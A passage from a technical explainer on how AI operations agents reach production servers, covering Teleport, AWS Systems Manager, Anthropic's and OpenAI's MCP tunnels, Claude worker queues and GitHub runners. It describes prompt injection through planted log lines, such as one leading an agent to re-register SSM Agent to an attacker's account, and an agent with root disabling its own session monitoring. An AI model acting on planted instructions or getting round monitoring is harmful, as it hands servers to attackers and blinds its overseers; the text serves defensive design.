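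Picard's account starts with a certificate that Teleport has issued to a user, but the severity rating in Teleport's advisory, which GitHub's *Teleport allows remote authentication bypass* (2025) reproduces, is for an attacker with no prior access. SecurityWeek's *Critical Authentication Bypass Flaw Patched in Teleport* gives the score as 9.8 out of 10. Exploiting CVE-2024-6387 in OpenSSH took thousands of attempts to get the timing right, but the advisory rates the Teleport attack as low in complexity.

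The flaw affected versions from 0.0.11 onwards. Teleport released a fix for each series from 12 to 17, starting with version 12.4.35 in series 12 and 17.5.2 in series 17. According to Teleport, the fix removed the special handling that allowed a certificate to stand in for a signing authority. The company withheld the technical details and the open-source patch until the end of June to give customers time to upgrade.

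Teleport's cloud service was unaffected, but the advisory told users to upgrade both the proxy and the connectors, because the hosts also check certificates. The shop would have to upgrade the connectors on its 200 web servers as well as the proxy.

Picard calls it Teleport's first critical vulnerability in a decade. Teleport then paid the security firm NCC Group to review the Go library, which led to nine more CVEs, although Picard still considers the library well hardened. A broker's customers depend heavily on such code, because the one-host limit, the ten-minute lifetime and the approval give no protection if a server accepts a certificate that the broker never issued.

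### What a recording adds when the AI agent works fast

Unlike a ProxyJump bastion, Teleport can keep a recording of the session in the Auth Service's storage, where an agent with root access to the web server cannot reach it. Engineers can then find out which files the agent deleted and in what order, and replay the terminal output if the session had a terminal.

The standard recording captures what a terminal displays. This suits engineers, who usually work in interactive sessions, better than AI agents, which often send a single command per connection with no terminal attached. The shop should therefore test what its recordings contain before relying on them. The same caution applies to Boundary, HashiCorp's relaying broker, because HashiCorp's *Session recording* describes Boundary's playback format as well suited to interactive shell activity.

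A terminal recording can also miss the command that matters. If the AI agent uploads a script and runs it, the recording shows the script's output but not the commands inside. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* describes a remedy that uses BPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. It logs each program as it starts, and each network connection, in a form that other software can search. An entry for the shop might look like this:

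```
{"event": "session.command", "user": "bot-shop-ai", "login": "root",
 "server_hostname": "web-117", "program": "rm",
 "argv": ["/var/log/shop/debug.log"], "return_code": 0}
```

Enhanced recording is off by default and needs a fairly recent kernel. A user with root access can interfere with it, so an agent given root access to repair web-117 could turn off the monitoring, either by mistake or because someone misled it. The recording may also miss work that the agent hands to another service, such as a scheduled job that runs after the session ends.

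The full disk could also prevent Teleport from recording the session. By default, Teleport writes the recording to the host's disk and uploads it when the session ends. Teleport's *Audit Events and Records* describes two settings for when recording fails. The default, "best effort", stops recording and lets the session continue, so the AI agent would delete files on web-117 with no recording. "Strict" ends the session, which would keep the agent from repairing the server. The shop would do better with synchronous recording, which sends each event straight to the Auth Service and writes no recording data to the host's disk. Teleport then ends the session if it can't record an event, so the connection to the Auth Service has to be reliable.

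Even a complete recording is of limited use during an incident. An AI agent can issue several commands in the time an engineer takes to read the output of one, and at night there may be no engineer watching. Teleport can summarise recordings with a language model, but only after they are uploaded, and each Auth Service runs at most 150 of these jobs at once. The model also reads whatever the session displayed, including any instructions planted in the logs, so it could be misled too.

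Live monitoring can limit the damage. HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* says that administrators can end live sessions in Boundary, and a company could write software that watches Teleport's structured events and raises an alarm when `rm` touches anything outside the log directory. But the event arrives after the program has started, so a single `rm` may finish before anybody can respond. A script working through 200 servers would leave more time to step in.

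## Connectors that dial out: AWS Systems Manager and the MCP tunnels

Teleport's connector dials out so that the web servers need no inbound port, but the caller still logs in over SSH. AWS Systems Manager also puts a connector on each server, but it can run commands without SSH. With the MCP tunnels that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026, a connector inside the private network passes requests to tools there, and it doesn't have to run on each server.

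### How Systems Manager runs a command on web-117

Systems Manager is AWS's service for administering servers remotely. Its connector, SSM Agent, comes preinstalled in many of the ready-made system images that customers use to start virtual servers, and it also runs on machines outside AWS.

If the shop rents web-117 from AWS, an administrator attaches a role to the server. A role is a named set of permissions in AWS's permission system, IAM (Identity and Access Management). The connector uses the role to contact Systems Manager.

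A server in the shop's own building has to register with AWS first, and Palo Alto Networks' *Living Off the Cloud* (2026) describes how. An administrator creates an activation ID and an activation code in AWS and enters both on the server. The connector generates a key pair on the server and computes a fingerprint from hardware details such as the network card's address. It sends AWS the ID, the code, the public key and the fingerprint. From then on, it signs its requests for credentials with the private key, and AWS returns temporary credentials if the signature and fingerprint match.

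According to AWS's *CreateActivation*, the activation code expires after 24 hours unless the administrator sets another date, at most 30 days ahead. Expiry only prevents new registrations. A machine that has already registered stays registered until somebody explicitly removes it, according to AWS's *Create a hybrid activation to register nodes with Systems Manager*.

When the disk on web-117 fills up, a tool on the vendor's side can call an AWS operation named SendCommand:

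```
aws ssm send-command --document-name "AWS-RunShellScript" \
  --targets "Key=InstanceIds,Values=i-0example117" \
  --parameters 'commands=["df -h"]'
```

1. The connector on web-117 already has an outbound encrypted connection open to AWS. According to AWS's *Reference*, it also contacts AWS every five minutes to confirm that it is running.
2. AWS checks whether the caller's IAM permissions allow this command on this server.
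3. AWS sends the connector a command document, a JSON or YAML file that describes the work. `AWS-RunShellScript` is a ready-made document that runs whatever shell text the caller supplies.
4. The connector runs the text as root and sends the status and output back to AWS, where the caller collects them.

The caller needs no SSH key or Linux password, and port 22 on web-117 can stay closed. AWS's *Working with SSM Agent* says the connector takes requests from the cloud service and "runs them as specified in the request". The connector does not evaluate the requests itself.

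Changing one argument would send the same text to the whole fleet. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a call that selects every machine with the tag `Environment=Production`. With a bastion, the AI agent would have to open 200 SSH sessions to reach the whole fleet.

Session Manager, the part of Systems Manager that Chotkowski and Kowalik use to reach their bastion, opens an interactive shell through the same kind of outbound connection. According to AWS's *Learn technical details about the SSM Agent*, the caller logs in as `ssm-user`, an account that the connector creates and gives sudo rights. An administrator can remove those rights, and the shop should do so if it wants its AI agent to inspect web-117 without being able to delete anything.

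### Who may send a command

AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent* states plainly that anyone allowed to send commands to the connector has root on the server. It recommends granting SendCommand and StartSession, the operation that opens a Session Manager shell, to only a few identities and limiting each one to servers with particular tags.

IAM can also limit which documents a caller may send. The shop could write its own document, `Shop-ClearOldLogs`, which runs one clean-up program, and give the AI agent's role these permissions:

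```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ssm:SendCommand",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ssm:eu-west-1:111122223333:document/Shop-ClearOldLogs"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ssm:SendCommand",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"ssm:resourceTag/Role": "web"}}
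    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement names the only document the agent may send, and the second limits it to servers with the tag `Role=web`. Together they work like a forced command in SSH, but the shop writes the rule once instead of on 200 servers. The rule is effective only if access to the document and tags is also controlled. Someone who can edit the document can make it run anything, and someone who can edit tags can add the customer database to the servers the agent may reach.

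Flaws in the connector's own code can also undo such a limit. AWS's *CVE-2026-81849* (2026) reports that the connector's file downloader failed to keep a file path inside its intended directory, so a user with permission to send only one document could write files as root. Versions before 3.3.4515.0 are vulnerable. AWS's *CVE-2026-89049* (2026), published two weeks later, reports a flaw in Session Manager's port forwarding. The connector failed to recognise different ways of writing the same network address, which could let a user with forwarding rights send requests to forbidden destinations. An attacker needs valid AWS credentials to use either flaw, so both are much harder to reach than the OpenSSH flaw that Qualys found. They matter most to a company that relies on narrow permissions to contain a misled AI agent.

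An AI agent can now call SendCommand through the MCP server that AWS (2026) opened to all customers in May 2026. The server has a single tool that can call any AWS operation the user's IAM permissions allow, out of more than 15,000 by AWS's count. AWS marks requests that arrive this way with a field named `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which IAM rules can check. The shop could therefore let its engineers send `AWS-RunShellScript` but refuse the same document when an AI agent sends it through AWS's server.

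The field records a request's route, not who made it. If an AI agent obtains an engineer's AWS credentials and calls AWS directly, the request looks like the engineer's. A separate role with narrow permissions would still apply to the agent whichever route it used.

### Registering the connector to an outsider's account

The connector runs commands for whichever AWS account it has registered with. *Abusing the SSM Agent as a Remote Access Trojan*, published by the security company Mitiga in July 2023, describes how an attacker who already controls a server can register its connector with the attacker's own AWS account, then use Systems Manager to keep control of the machine. The attacker doesn't need a remote access trojan, which is malicious software that does the same job, because the connector is already on the server and carries Amazon's signature.

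Mitiga worked out two versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker stops the connector, registers it again as if web-117 were a machine outside AWS, and restarts it. The connector then runs commands from the attacker's account as root, even after a reboot. The attacker needs root access to do this, and web-117 disappears from the shop's own Systems Manager console.

In the second version, the attacker starts another copy of the connector beside the original. The shop's copy keeps working and its console looks normal, but two copies are running where there should be one. The attacker also has to make sure the extra copy restarts after a reboot.

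Mitiga also got the connector to take commands from a server unrelated to AWS. The connector accepts ordinary proxy settings, which the researchers used to redirect its traffic to their own imitation of the Systems Manager service.

Help Net Security's *Attackers can turn AWS SSM agents into remote access trojans* (2023) reports that an AWS spokesperson said the software was behaving as designed and that an attacker would first need root credentials and access to the server. That is correct for the first version, but Mitiga says that one form of the second works on Linux without root. Both versions let an attacker quietly keep access to a server they already control, but not gain that access in the first place.

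It also exposes a weakness in the firewall rule that lets the shop's servers connect to AWS for Systems Manager. An attacker's AWS account is reached through the same AWS addresses, so the rule lets the hijacked connector through too. Mitiga reports that AWS recommends a VPC endpoint, a private entrance to an AWS service from within the customer's own AWS network. A policy on the endpoint can restrict commands to those from the shop's account or organisation. The endpoint helps only if web-117 has no other way out to the internet.

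Mitiga also recommends removing the connector from the list of programs that antivirus software trusts, and watching for a second copy or an unfamiliar registration on the server. SANS, a security training organisation, tells investigators to look closely at any new activation code in their own account, because companies have few legitimate reasons to create one.

An AI agent makes the first step easier for an attacker. Mitiga's re-registration fits on one line of shell. An attacker with no access to web-117 could plant that line in a log as repair advice, including an activation code from their own account. If the agent can run any command as root and follows the advice, the attacker controls the server through a separate connection, so cutting off the agent's access won't remove the attacker's. An agent restricted to `Shop-ClearOldLogs` can't run the line.

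Attackers can also go from the server to the AWS account. Palo Alto Networks, which sells software that detects such attacks, describes how an intruder with root on a machine outside AWS can copy the connector's registration key, its fingerprint and its temporary credentials from the disk, then use them to call AWS as that machine. If the administrator gave the machine's role broad permissions, the intruder can read stored files, databases and passwords. The role on web-117 should therefore grant little beyond what the connector needs, a restriction that costs nothing.

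### A request through Anthropic's tunnel

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model reads the list, chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. For web-117, the resulting request might be:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "clear_old_logs", "arguments": {"host": "web-117"}}}
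```

The MCP server does the work and returns the result as text or data, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

If the shop runs its MCP server on a private network, Anthropic's computers can't reach it directly. Anthropic's tunnel bridges the gap with two programs that the shop runs. One is cloudflared, an open-source connector from the network company Cloudflare. The other is Anthropic's proxy, which passes each request to the right MCP server. Anthropic also assigns the tunnel a domain, under which the shop chooses a name for each MCP server, such as `ops.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`. Anthropic and its developer documentation describe the route of a request:

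1. cloudflared connects outward to the tunnel edge, a group of Cloudflare servers, identifies itself with a secret called the tunnel token, and keeps the connection open.
2. The AI agent calls `clear_old_logs`, and Anthropic's back end sends the request towards the `ops` address. Anthropic and Cloudflare identify themselves to each other with certificates.
3. Through the tunnel, Anthropic's back end sets up a second encrypted connection, this time with the shop's proxy. The edge and cloudflared carry the encrypted bytes but can't read them.
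4. The proxy decrypts the request, looks up which server the name `ops` stands for, checks that the server's address is in a permitted range, and forwards the request.
5. The MCP server checks the caller's OAuth token, deletes the logs on web-117 and returns the result by the same route. OAuth is a widely used standard in which a caller presents a token that carries particular permissions.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 each contain one of the three layers of protection that Anthropic lists. The first two layers use TLS, the encryption that also secures ordinary websites. In mutual TLS, both sides must present a certificate.

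| Layer | Between | What it is for | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer mutual TLS | Anthropic and Cloudflare | Keeps strangers from sending requests into the tunnel | A harmful request that Anthropic's side sends |
| Inner TLS | Anthropic and the shop's proxy | Keeps Cloudflare from reading the contents | Anyone who controls either end |
| OAuth | The caller and the MCP server | Keeps callers without permission from using a tool | A misled AI agent with a valid token |

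The inner layer depends on a private key that only the shop holds. During set-up, a program on the shop's side creates a certificate authority and uses it to sign the proxy's certificate. The program also registers the authority's public certificate with Anthropic, which won't use the tunnel until then. Anthropic can then tell the shop's proxy from an impostor, and Cloudflare can't decrypt the traffic.

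Cloudflare still learns the public address of the machine that runs cloudflared, a fingerprint of that machine, the tunnel's subdomain, and when and how much data passes. Anthropic can read every request and response because its model needs them to use the tools. According to Anthropic, the proxy is the first place inside the shop's network where a request becomes readable. The sample configuration uses plain HTTP between the proxy and the MCP server, so an intruder on that part of the network could read the OAuth tokens. The proxy also supports encryption for this connection, and the shop would do well to turn it on.

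### What the customer has to look after

According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels reference*, the proxy chooses a destination by hostname alone and passes on the rest of the URL unchanged, so it doesn't filter out dangerous requests. By default, it may connect to any of the almost 18 million private IP addresses. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends limiting this to the smallest range that covers the MCP servers, requiring OAuth on each server, and offering only the tools each one needs.

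Anthropic is responsible for sending Claude's requests only to tunnels that belong to the same customer. The customer is responsible for everything that passes through the tunnel and must follow Cloudflare's acceptable use rules. It must also renew the proxy's certificate, which lasts 90 days if Anthropic's setup program created it. If the renewal job fails unnoticed, the shop may not find out until a disk fills up and the AI agent can't get in.

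Someone who steals both the tunnel token and one of the TLS private keys can impersonate the proxy, read requests, including the OAuth tokens in them, and answer those requests. They could report that web-117 is healthy, or return text that tells the AI agent to do something harmful with its other tools. The shop should store the two secrets in different places if it can, and replace both after any suspected break-in. Archiving the tunnel makes a stolen token useless.

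Availability is also a problem. Anthropic offers the tunnels as a research preview and doesn't promise uptime, support or that they will continue to exist. Cloudflare makes no availability commitment for the underlying connection. The shop can run copies of the two programs on several machines, but that only protects against failures on its own side. Making this tunnel the only way to repair a production host would be unwise.

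### How OpenAI's tunnel differs

OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel uses a connector, `tunnel-client`, that contacts OpenAI's servers directly over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol websites use, rather than through another company's service. *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* (Kurylenko, 2026) explains that OpenAI avoided an intermediary because it would mean another contract, another security review and another party that learns who connects to what. Anthropic's arrangement with Cloudflare has these drawbacks, although an inner layer of TLS encryption keeps the contents private.

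`tunnel-client` polls OpenAI for work, and OpenAI holds the connection open until a request arrives or the time runs out, a technique called long polling. Kurylenko writes that company firewalls and proxies already handle this kind of traffic, and that the client takes only as much work as it can process. This works much like a job queue, except that a product such as ChatGPT is waiting for the response. OpenAI warns that requests fail while the client is offline.

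OpenAI relays all requests and responses, so it can read them, as Anthropic can with its own tunnel. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026) describes a runtime key that lets the client collect requests, and a separate administrator key for creating and changing tunnels, which customers should not use for the long-running client. A thief with the runtime key and the tunnel's ID could probably run a second client and collect some of the shop's requests. To do the same to Anthropic's customer, a thief would need both a token and a TLS key. OpenAI's customers can add a client certificate, which would bring their protection closer to Anthropic's if OpenAI then rejected clients without one.

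The client is open source, so the shop's security staff can check what it does inside their network. Its Harpoon feature handles internal services that don't support MCP. For each permitted service, the shop sets a label, the allowed request methods, and limits on time and response size. OpenAI's side can call a service only by its label and can't choose an address. If the service does one thing, such as restarting a named web server, this comes close to a declared action. A label for a general administration service would allow much more.

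OpenAI's tunnel can serve several organisations and ChatGPT workspaces at once, and each one the shop adds means more people and AI agents may send requests to the same MCP server. OpenAI records when somebody creates, changes or deletes a tunnel, but the tunnel doesn't add each request to ChatGPT's compliance log. The app that uses the tunnel has its own logging. To get a full record of tool calls, the shop can have its MCP server log them, preferably to a machine the AI agent can't change.

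### Why one vendor chose a connector

Cleric sells an AI agent that investigates production incidents, so it needs access to many customers' networks. *How Cleric uses tsnet to securely automate software operations* (Saah, 2026) explains why the company chose a connector. The post is a vendor's account, written by a Cleric engineer and published on the blog of Tailscale, whose networking software Cleric uses.

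Cleric considered several alternatives. Customers could have put an authenticated proxy in front of their internal services, but each would have had to build and maintain its own, and Cleric would have had to adapt to every version. Linking the customer's cloud network to Cleric's would have meant resolving address range conflicts and changing routing tables. Saah thinks VPNs and bastions often let a caller see far more of the network than the job requires.

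Cleric's connector is a single program that the customer runs with a list of the services it may expose. Only the listed services appear to the AI agent, each as a separate device on a private encrypted network. Saah writes that the design has run in production for several months and in some cases saves weeks of set-up, but gives no measurements.

Saah also overstates the model's security by writing that it makes moving from one system to another impossible. The list controls which services the AI agent can contact, and an auditor can read it quickly, which is an advantage over a carelessly configured bastion. But it doesn't control what the agent may do with those services. One of the three services in Cleric's diagram is the control interface of a Kubernetes cluster. An agent with read-only credentials can use it to see what is running, but one with an administrator's credentials could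 start new programs across the whole cluster, and those programs could contact services that aren't on the list.

Connectors that dial out can let a project skip security review, a risk that vendors mention less often than the convenience that attracted Cleric. A new inbound firewall rule usually prompts a review, and OpenAI recommends its client for cases where the security team won't approve such a rule. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems* quotes a commenter who calls the compliance team "the real bottleneck for production agents, not the model". Without a review, nobody may examine the tools behind the connector.

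### What gets through when the inbound port is closed

Closing the port does remove a serious danger, because an attacker can't use a flaw like CVE-2024-6387 from the internet if no SSH server answers there. Arctic Wolf's *From CitrixBleed 2 to Cloudflared* shows that this danger is current. In 2026 the security company investigated break-ins by users of the Anubis ransomware, who got in with valid VPN credentials or through a flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment. Both routes depend on a device that accepts connections from outside.

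Once inside, the Anubis attackers used legitimate remote-administration programs to keep control, and Arctic Wolf names cloudflared among their tools. A firewall rule that lets any machine connect to Cloudflare's tunnel servers would let out an intruder's tunnel as well as Anthropic's, much as a rule for AWS lets out a hijacked SSM connector. Anthropic advises customers to restrict what the two tunnel programs can reach. The shop should also allow only the machine that runs cloudflared to connect to Cloudflare's tunnel servers.

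An outside attacker's way in is now the provider's API. With AWS, a stolen access key that permits SendCommand is enough to run commands on web-117. Anthropic's tunnel addresses accept connections only from Claude, but anyone with a suitable API key for the shop's workspace can ask Claude to call the MCP server from anywhere. The shop may have given such keys to developers who have nothing to do with its web servers. OAuth protects against misuse of these keys because the caller also needs a token that the MCP server accepts. It offers less protection against an intruder inside Anthropic, because the token passes through Anthropic's systems when the shop's software supplies it with each request.

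Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that databases, private APIs, knowledge bases and ticketing systems can become tools. The tunnel carries a request to search a knowledge base in the same way as a request to repair a web server, although only the repair tool can delete the server's files. The search tool can still leak information.

Both tunnels also end at the MCP server, which still has to reach web-117. It might log in over SSH or call Systems Manager, but either way it needs a credential that works on all 200 web servers, since any of their disks may fill up. An intruder who takes over the MCP server gains that credential, as they would on a bastion that logs in to the web servers itself. Nobody can connect to the MCP server directly from the internet, but the AI agent's requests still reach it, and a flaw in how it handles their arguments could expose the credential.

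The choice of tools therefore decides most of what an attacker can do. If the shop's MCP server offers `run_command`, which takes a hostname and any shell text and runs it as root, an AI agent that follows an instruction planted in a log could wipe all 200 servers without anyone stealing a key or breaking any of the tunnel's three layers. If the server instead offers `disk_usage`, `clear_old_logs` and `restart_web`, each of which accepts only the name of a web server, the same agent could delete logs that somebody needed or restart healthy servers during the busiest hour. The shop could limit the damage from restarts by having the MCP server refuse a second one until the first machine is serving pages again.

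## Job queues that hosts pull from: Claude's self-hosted workers and GitHub runners

AWS's connector and Anthropic's tunnel keep a connection open, so a request can arrive at any moment. A job queue holds work in a central list until a worker fetches it. The worker claims an item, runs it, posts the result and polls for the next one. If web-117 is briefly offline, the work is still in the queue when it comes back, whereas a request through OpenAI's tunnel fails while the client is down.

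The two designs can look almost the same on the network. GitHub's job service holds each worker's request for a job open for up to 50 seconds, according to Depot's *GitHub Actions Runner architecture*. Buildkite's *Network requirements* describes a similar service that can either wait for workers to poll or stream jobs to them. The practical difference is that a queue worker takes a new job only when it is ready.

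Queues also differ in what an item contains. Some hold complete jobs, with every command written out so an engineer can read it beforehand. In Anthropic's queue for Claude, an item only starts a session, and nobody knows yet which commands will follow.

### A Claude session, from the queue to the shell

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running AI agents. By default, an agent's tools run on Anthropic's computers in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Since May 2026, Anthropic has also offered self-hosted sandboxes, in which Claude stays on Anthropic's side but the tools run on the customer's machines. The customer creates an "environment", which acts as the queue, and starts a worker that needs only outbound HTTPS. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* and its API reference, Anthropic's *Work*, describe what happens next:

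1. The shop's monitoring system notices the full disk. It uses a Claude API key to create a session and sends a message describing the problem. Anthropic puts the session in the queue.
2. The worker asks for work. Each request waits up to 999 milliseconds for an item to arrive, and then the worker asks again, so an idle worker should receive the session within about a second.
3. The worker acknowledges the item, which removes it from the queue. If it doesn't do so within five seconds, another worker can claim the item.
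4. The worker downloads the agent's skills, which are files of instructions and scripts for particular tasks.
5. Claude requests a tool call, such as running `df -h` in a shell. The worker runs the command and posts the output, and Claude reads it before choosing the next command.
6. Throughout the session, the worker sends heartbeats to keep its claim. A heartbeat can include the time of the previous one, and Anthropic rejects it if the times don't match. This prevents two workers from holding the same session.

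The item in step 2 looks roughly like this:

```
{"type": "work", "id": "work_...", "state": "queued",
 "environment_id": "env_...",
 "data": {"type": "session", "id": "session_..."},
 "created_at": "2026-12-05T02:40:00Z"}
```

It contains no commands, so an engineer who approved it would only be allowing the AI agent to start work. From step 5 onwards, the exchange is as interactive as an SSH session, and the standard tools include a bash shell and tools for reading, writing and searching files. The shop therefore can't assume someone has reviewed the commands just because they come from a queue.

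Anthropic can also send a notice to a web address when there is work, so that customers start a worker only when they need one. This avoids keeping an idle worker running, but the address has to accept connections from Anthropic, so the shop would have a listening port again.

### Sending the session to the right server

The repair has to happen on web-117. A Claude worker requests work from an environment, and the request has no field for choosing a host. If all 200 web servers ran workers for the same environment, any of them could claim the session, and Claude might examine a healthy disk while the outage continued. The shop could create a separate environment for each server, but someone would have to generate all 200 keys by hand in Anthropic's web console.

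It would be simpler to run one worker on a separate management machine and let the AI agent log in to web-117 from there over SSH. But that machine would need a credential for all 200 servers, just as the MCP server behind a tunnel would.

A separate machine does make isolation easier. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* describes how to isolate sessions with Kubernetes. A small program polls the queue and gives each session its own pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit). The pod runs without root access on a read-only file system, can contact little besides Anthropic, and is deleted when the session ends. Agent Sandbox prefers this to long-lived workers because a long-lived worker keeps the environment's key and reuses the same working directory for every session.

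A pod locked down this tightly can't reach web-117 either. The shop would have to open a route and supply a login, and the agent could then do whatever that login allowed. The sandbox protects the management machine and other sessions from a misled agent, but not web-117.

### GitHub jobs that are complete before they start

GitHub Actions runs jobs that a company defines in workflow files, which it stores in its repository alongside its code. GitHub calls the workers runners. It supplies runners of its own, and customers can install the same software on their machines. The shop could put a runner on web-117 and write this workflow:

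```
name: Clear old logs on web-117
on: workflow_dispatch
jobs:
  repair:
    runs-on: [self-hosted, web-117]
    steps:
      - run: sudo /usr/local/sbin/clear-old-logs
      - run: sudo systemctl restart shop-web
      - run: curl --fail http://localhost/health
```

The line `on: workflow_dispatch` lets a person or program start the job on request. The label `web-117` sends the job to the right server, which Anthropic's queue can't do. According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, the runner connects outward on port 443, and GitHub assigns the job to an idle runner with matching labels. If that runner doesn't start the job within 60 seconds, GitHub puts it back in the queue. A job still waiting after 24 hours fails.

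An engineer can read these three commands before anything runs. The AI agent could write the file and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody else reviews and merges. The agent would then need no login on web-117.

But requiring review on the main branch isn't enough, because GitHub can run a workflow as soon as somebody pushes it to a side branch. If the AI agent is allowed to push branches to a repository that can use the runner, it can run any command the runner's account allows. The shop should have the agent submit its changes from a separate repository that has no access to the runner.

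A reviewed file can also run code the reviewer never saw, and the review doesn't protect the shop from that code. Somebody may have changed `clear-old-logs` on the server since the review. Workflows often download ready-made steps from other people's repositories by version label, and a repository's owner can move the label to different code.

### GitOps: the cluster fetches its own configuration

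GitOps is a stricter form of pulling. A repository describes a system's intended state, such as which version of each program to run and with what settings. Inside a Kubernetes cluster, a controller such as Argo CD or Flux fetches the approved description every few minutes and changes the cluster to match. Ordinary servers can do something similar with the pull mode of Ansible, a configuration tool.

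The AI agent needs permission only to propose changes, because nobody sends the cluster a command. Every approved change stays in the repository's history, and an engineer can undo a change by restoring the earlier version.

This would suit the lasting repair on web-117. If the debug log grew because somebody left debug logging on, the agent can propose changing one setting from `debug` to `info`, and an engineer can review that in seconds. With GitOps, the repair also belongs in the repository because a controller may reverse a setting that the agent changes directly on the server.

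GitOps is much less suitable for the immediate problem, because a description of the desired state has no natural place for a one-time action like deleting a particular file now. The agent also can't use the repository to find out what filled the disk. It would need monitoring data or a separate read-only channel for that.

Control of the cluster now depends on who can merge changes. The controller usually has broad permissions because it must be able to create and remove almost anything. Anyone who takes over a reviewer's account or can bypass the review rule has those permissions too.

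### The full disk at 2:40 AM

A Claude worker would probably get the shop running again first. The agent starts within about a second of the alert and follows the same steps it would over SSH. Each command takes a round trip to Anthropic plus the time Claude needs to choose it, so the whole repair might take a few minutes. By default, the agent does all of this without human approval.

Suppose instead that every command has to go through a reviewed GitHub job. If the repair takes six commands and the engineer on call needs five minutes to read and approve each one, customers see errors for at least half an hour, which is longer than if the engineer made the repair alone.

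A compromise is to approve the investigation in advance. The shop can write a workflow that prints the disk usage, the 20 largest files and the last lines of the service's log, and let the AI agent start it at any time. The agent then submits the deletion as a complete job, and the engineer reads only that job. A line planted in the log could still mislead the agent, but the engineer would see the resulting command before it ran. If the cause is something the workflow doesn't report, the agent has to wait for another approval.

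Queued work can also run too late. If web-117 goes down at 2:50 AM with a restart in GitHub's queue, the restart may run when the server comes back at noon, during the busiest hour. Anthropic also keeps an unclaimed session in the queue instead of reporting a failure. A late Claude session is somewhat safer than a late GitHub job, because the agent will normally check the disk first and may notice that nothing is left to fix. A fixed list of commands will run anyway unless its first step is such a check.

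The shop should also check before an emergency that workers are polling the queue. Anthropic reports how many workers have polled for work in the last 30 seconds and how long the oldest item has waited, and the shop can set an alert on either figure. A full disk on web-117 may also stop a worker there. GitHub's runner writes logs and job files, and Claude's worker downloads skills, so each needs disk space that the web service can't fill.

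### Who may add work

The worker opens no inbound port, so an attacker's easiest route is usually to put an item in the queue. The worker will run that item with the same authority as a legitimate item.

In Anthropic's system, anyone with a Claude API key can create a session. Pluto Security examined the cloud-hosted version of Managed Agents in April 2026 and found that one key gave access to every agent, session and event log in its workspace, and that a company couldn't limit a developer to particular agents. As with Anthropic's tunnel, someone with a key issued for unrelated work could therefore reach the web servers, unless the shop keeps repairs in a separate workspace.

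Anthropic has a similar queue for Claude Code, its AI programming agent. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions on self-hosted workers run code "on behalf of everyone who can dispatch a session to the environment". Staff can start a session from a browser, phone or desktop computer, and an automated routine can also start one, according to *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*. *Self-hosted environments reference* explains that, by default, each worker serves only the owner of the first session it receives. This keeps employees' files separate, but an attacker who has taken over an employee's account gets the same access as that employee.

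On GitHub, strangers can sometimes add jobs to the queue. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises companies never to use their own runners with a public repository, because anyone can copy the repository, propose a change and potentially run code on the runner. Some workflows start when somebody posts a comment. In a private repository, fewer parties can add jobs, but they include every employee, program and access token that can push a branch.

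Claude's permission settings offer some protection after a session starts. Pluto Security found that all eight built-in tools, including the shell, were on by default and ran without confirmation. A customer can require confirmation for each call, which pauses the session until the customer's software allows or denies the call. But the software sends its answer as an event through Anthropic's API, so a thief with the API key could start a session and then approve its commands.

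The worker itself can enforce a firmer limit. Anthropic's programming libraries let customers replace the standard tools with their own, so the shop could build a worker with the same three narrow tools as its MCP server and no shell. This worker couldn't run arbitrary shell commands, even if an intruder had changed the agent's settings on Anthropic's side. The shop would have to write and maintain the worker, and its checks on each tool's arguments would have to be sound.

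### Keys and secrets on the worker's machine

A Claude worker identifies itself with an environment key. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, this key lets its holder collect sessions from one environment's queue and send back results. A thief can't use it to create sessions but could claim one before the shop's worker does. The thief could then read the agent's requests and return false results, as could someone impersonating the proxy in Anthropic's tunnel. Revoking the key blocks the thief's next request, but Anthropic says it cannot tell when a key has leaked.

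If the worker runs on web-117, an intruder who breaks in through the shop's software and gains root access can steal the environment key, then collect sessions meant for any other server in the same environment. Anthropic recommends a separate workspace and environment for each group of machines or users that shouldn't trust one another. It can also issue a secret for a single session, which the worker uses in place of the environment key. Claude Code's workers can start with a single-use credential instead of a shared one.

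The Claude API key is more dangerous to lose. Anthropic tells customers to keep it off the worker's machine because the agent's tool calls could read it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the key as a credential for the whole organisation. Anyone who obtained it from web-117 could add work to the queue.

Most servers have other secrets too. Web-117 probably needs a database password to serve its pages. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes an attack on users of Trivy, a security scanner, in which malicious code searched the file systems of customers' own GitHub runners for credentials. Running the worker under a separate Linux account prevents it from reading files that only the web service should read. A separate account doesn't protect them if the worker runs as root, because Claude's tools have the same permissions as the worker.

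For web-117, a sensible arrangement is an ordinary account that may use sudo only for the clean-up program and the restart. Anthropic also recommends limiting which outside addresses the worker's machine can contact, so that a misled agent can't easily send data elsewhere.

GitHub's runner updates itself by default, which also makes the shop depend on GitHub's software releases. The shop can turn off automatic updates and test each version first, but GitHub stops sending jobs to a runner that falls more than 30 days behind. If the runner is missing a critical security update, GitHub stops immediately.

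### How the Shai-Hulud worm used GitHub's runners

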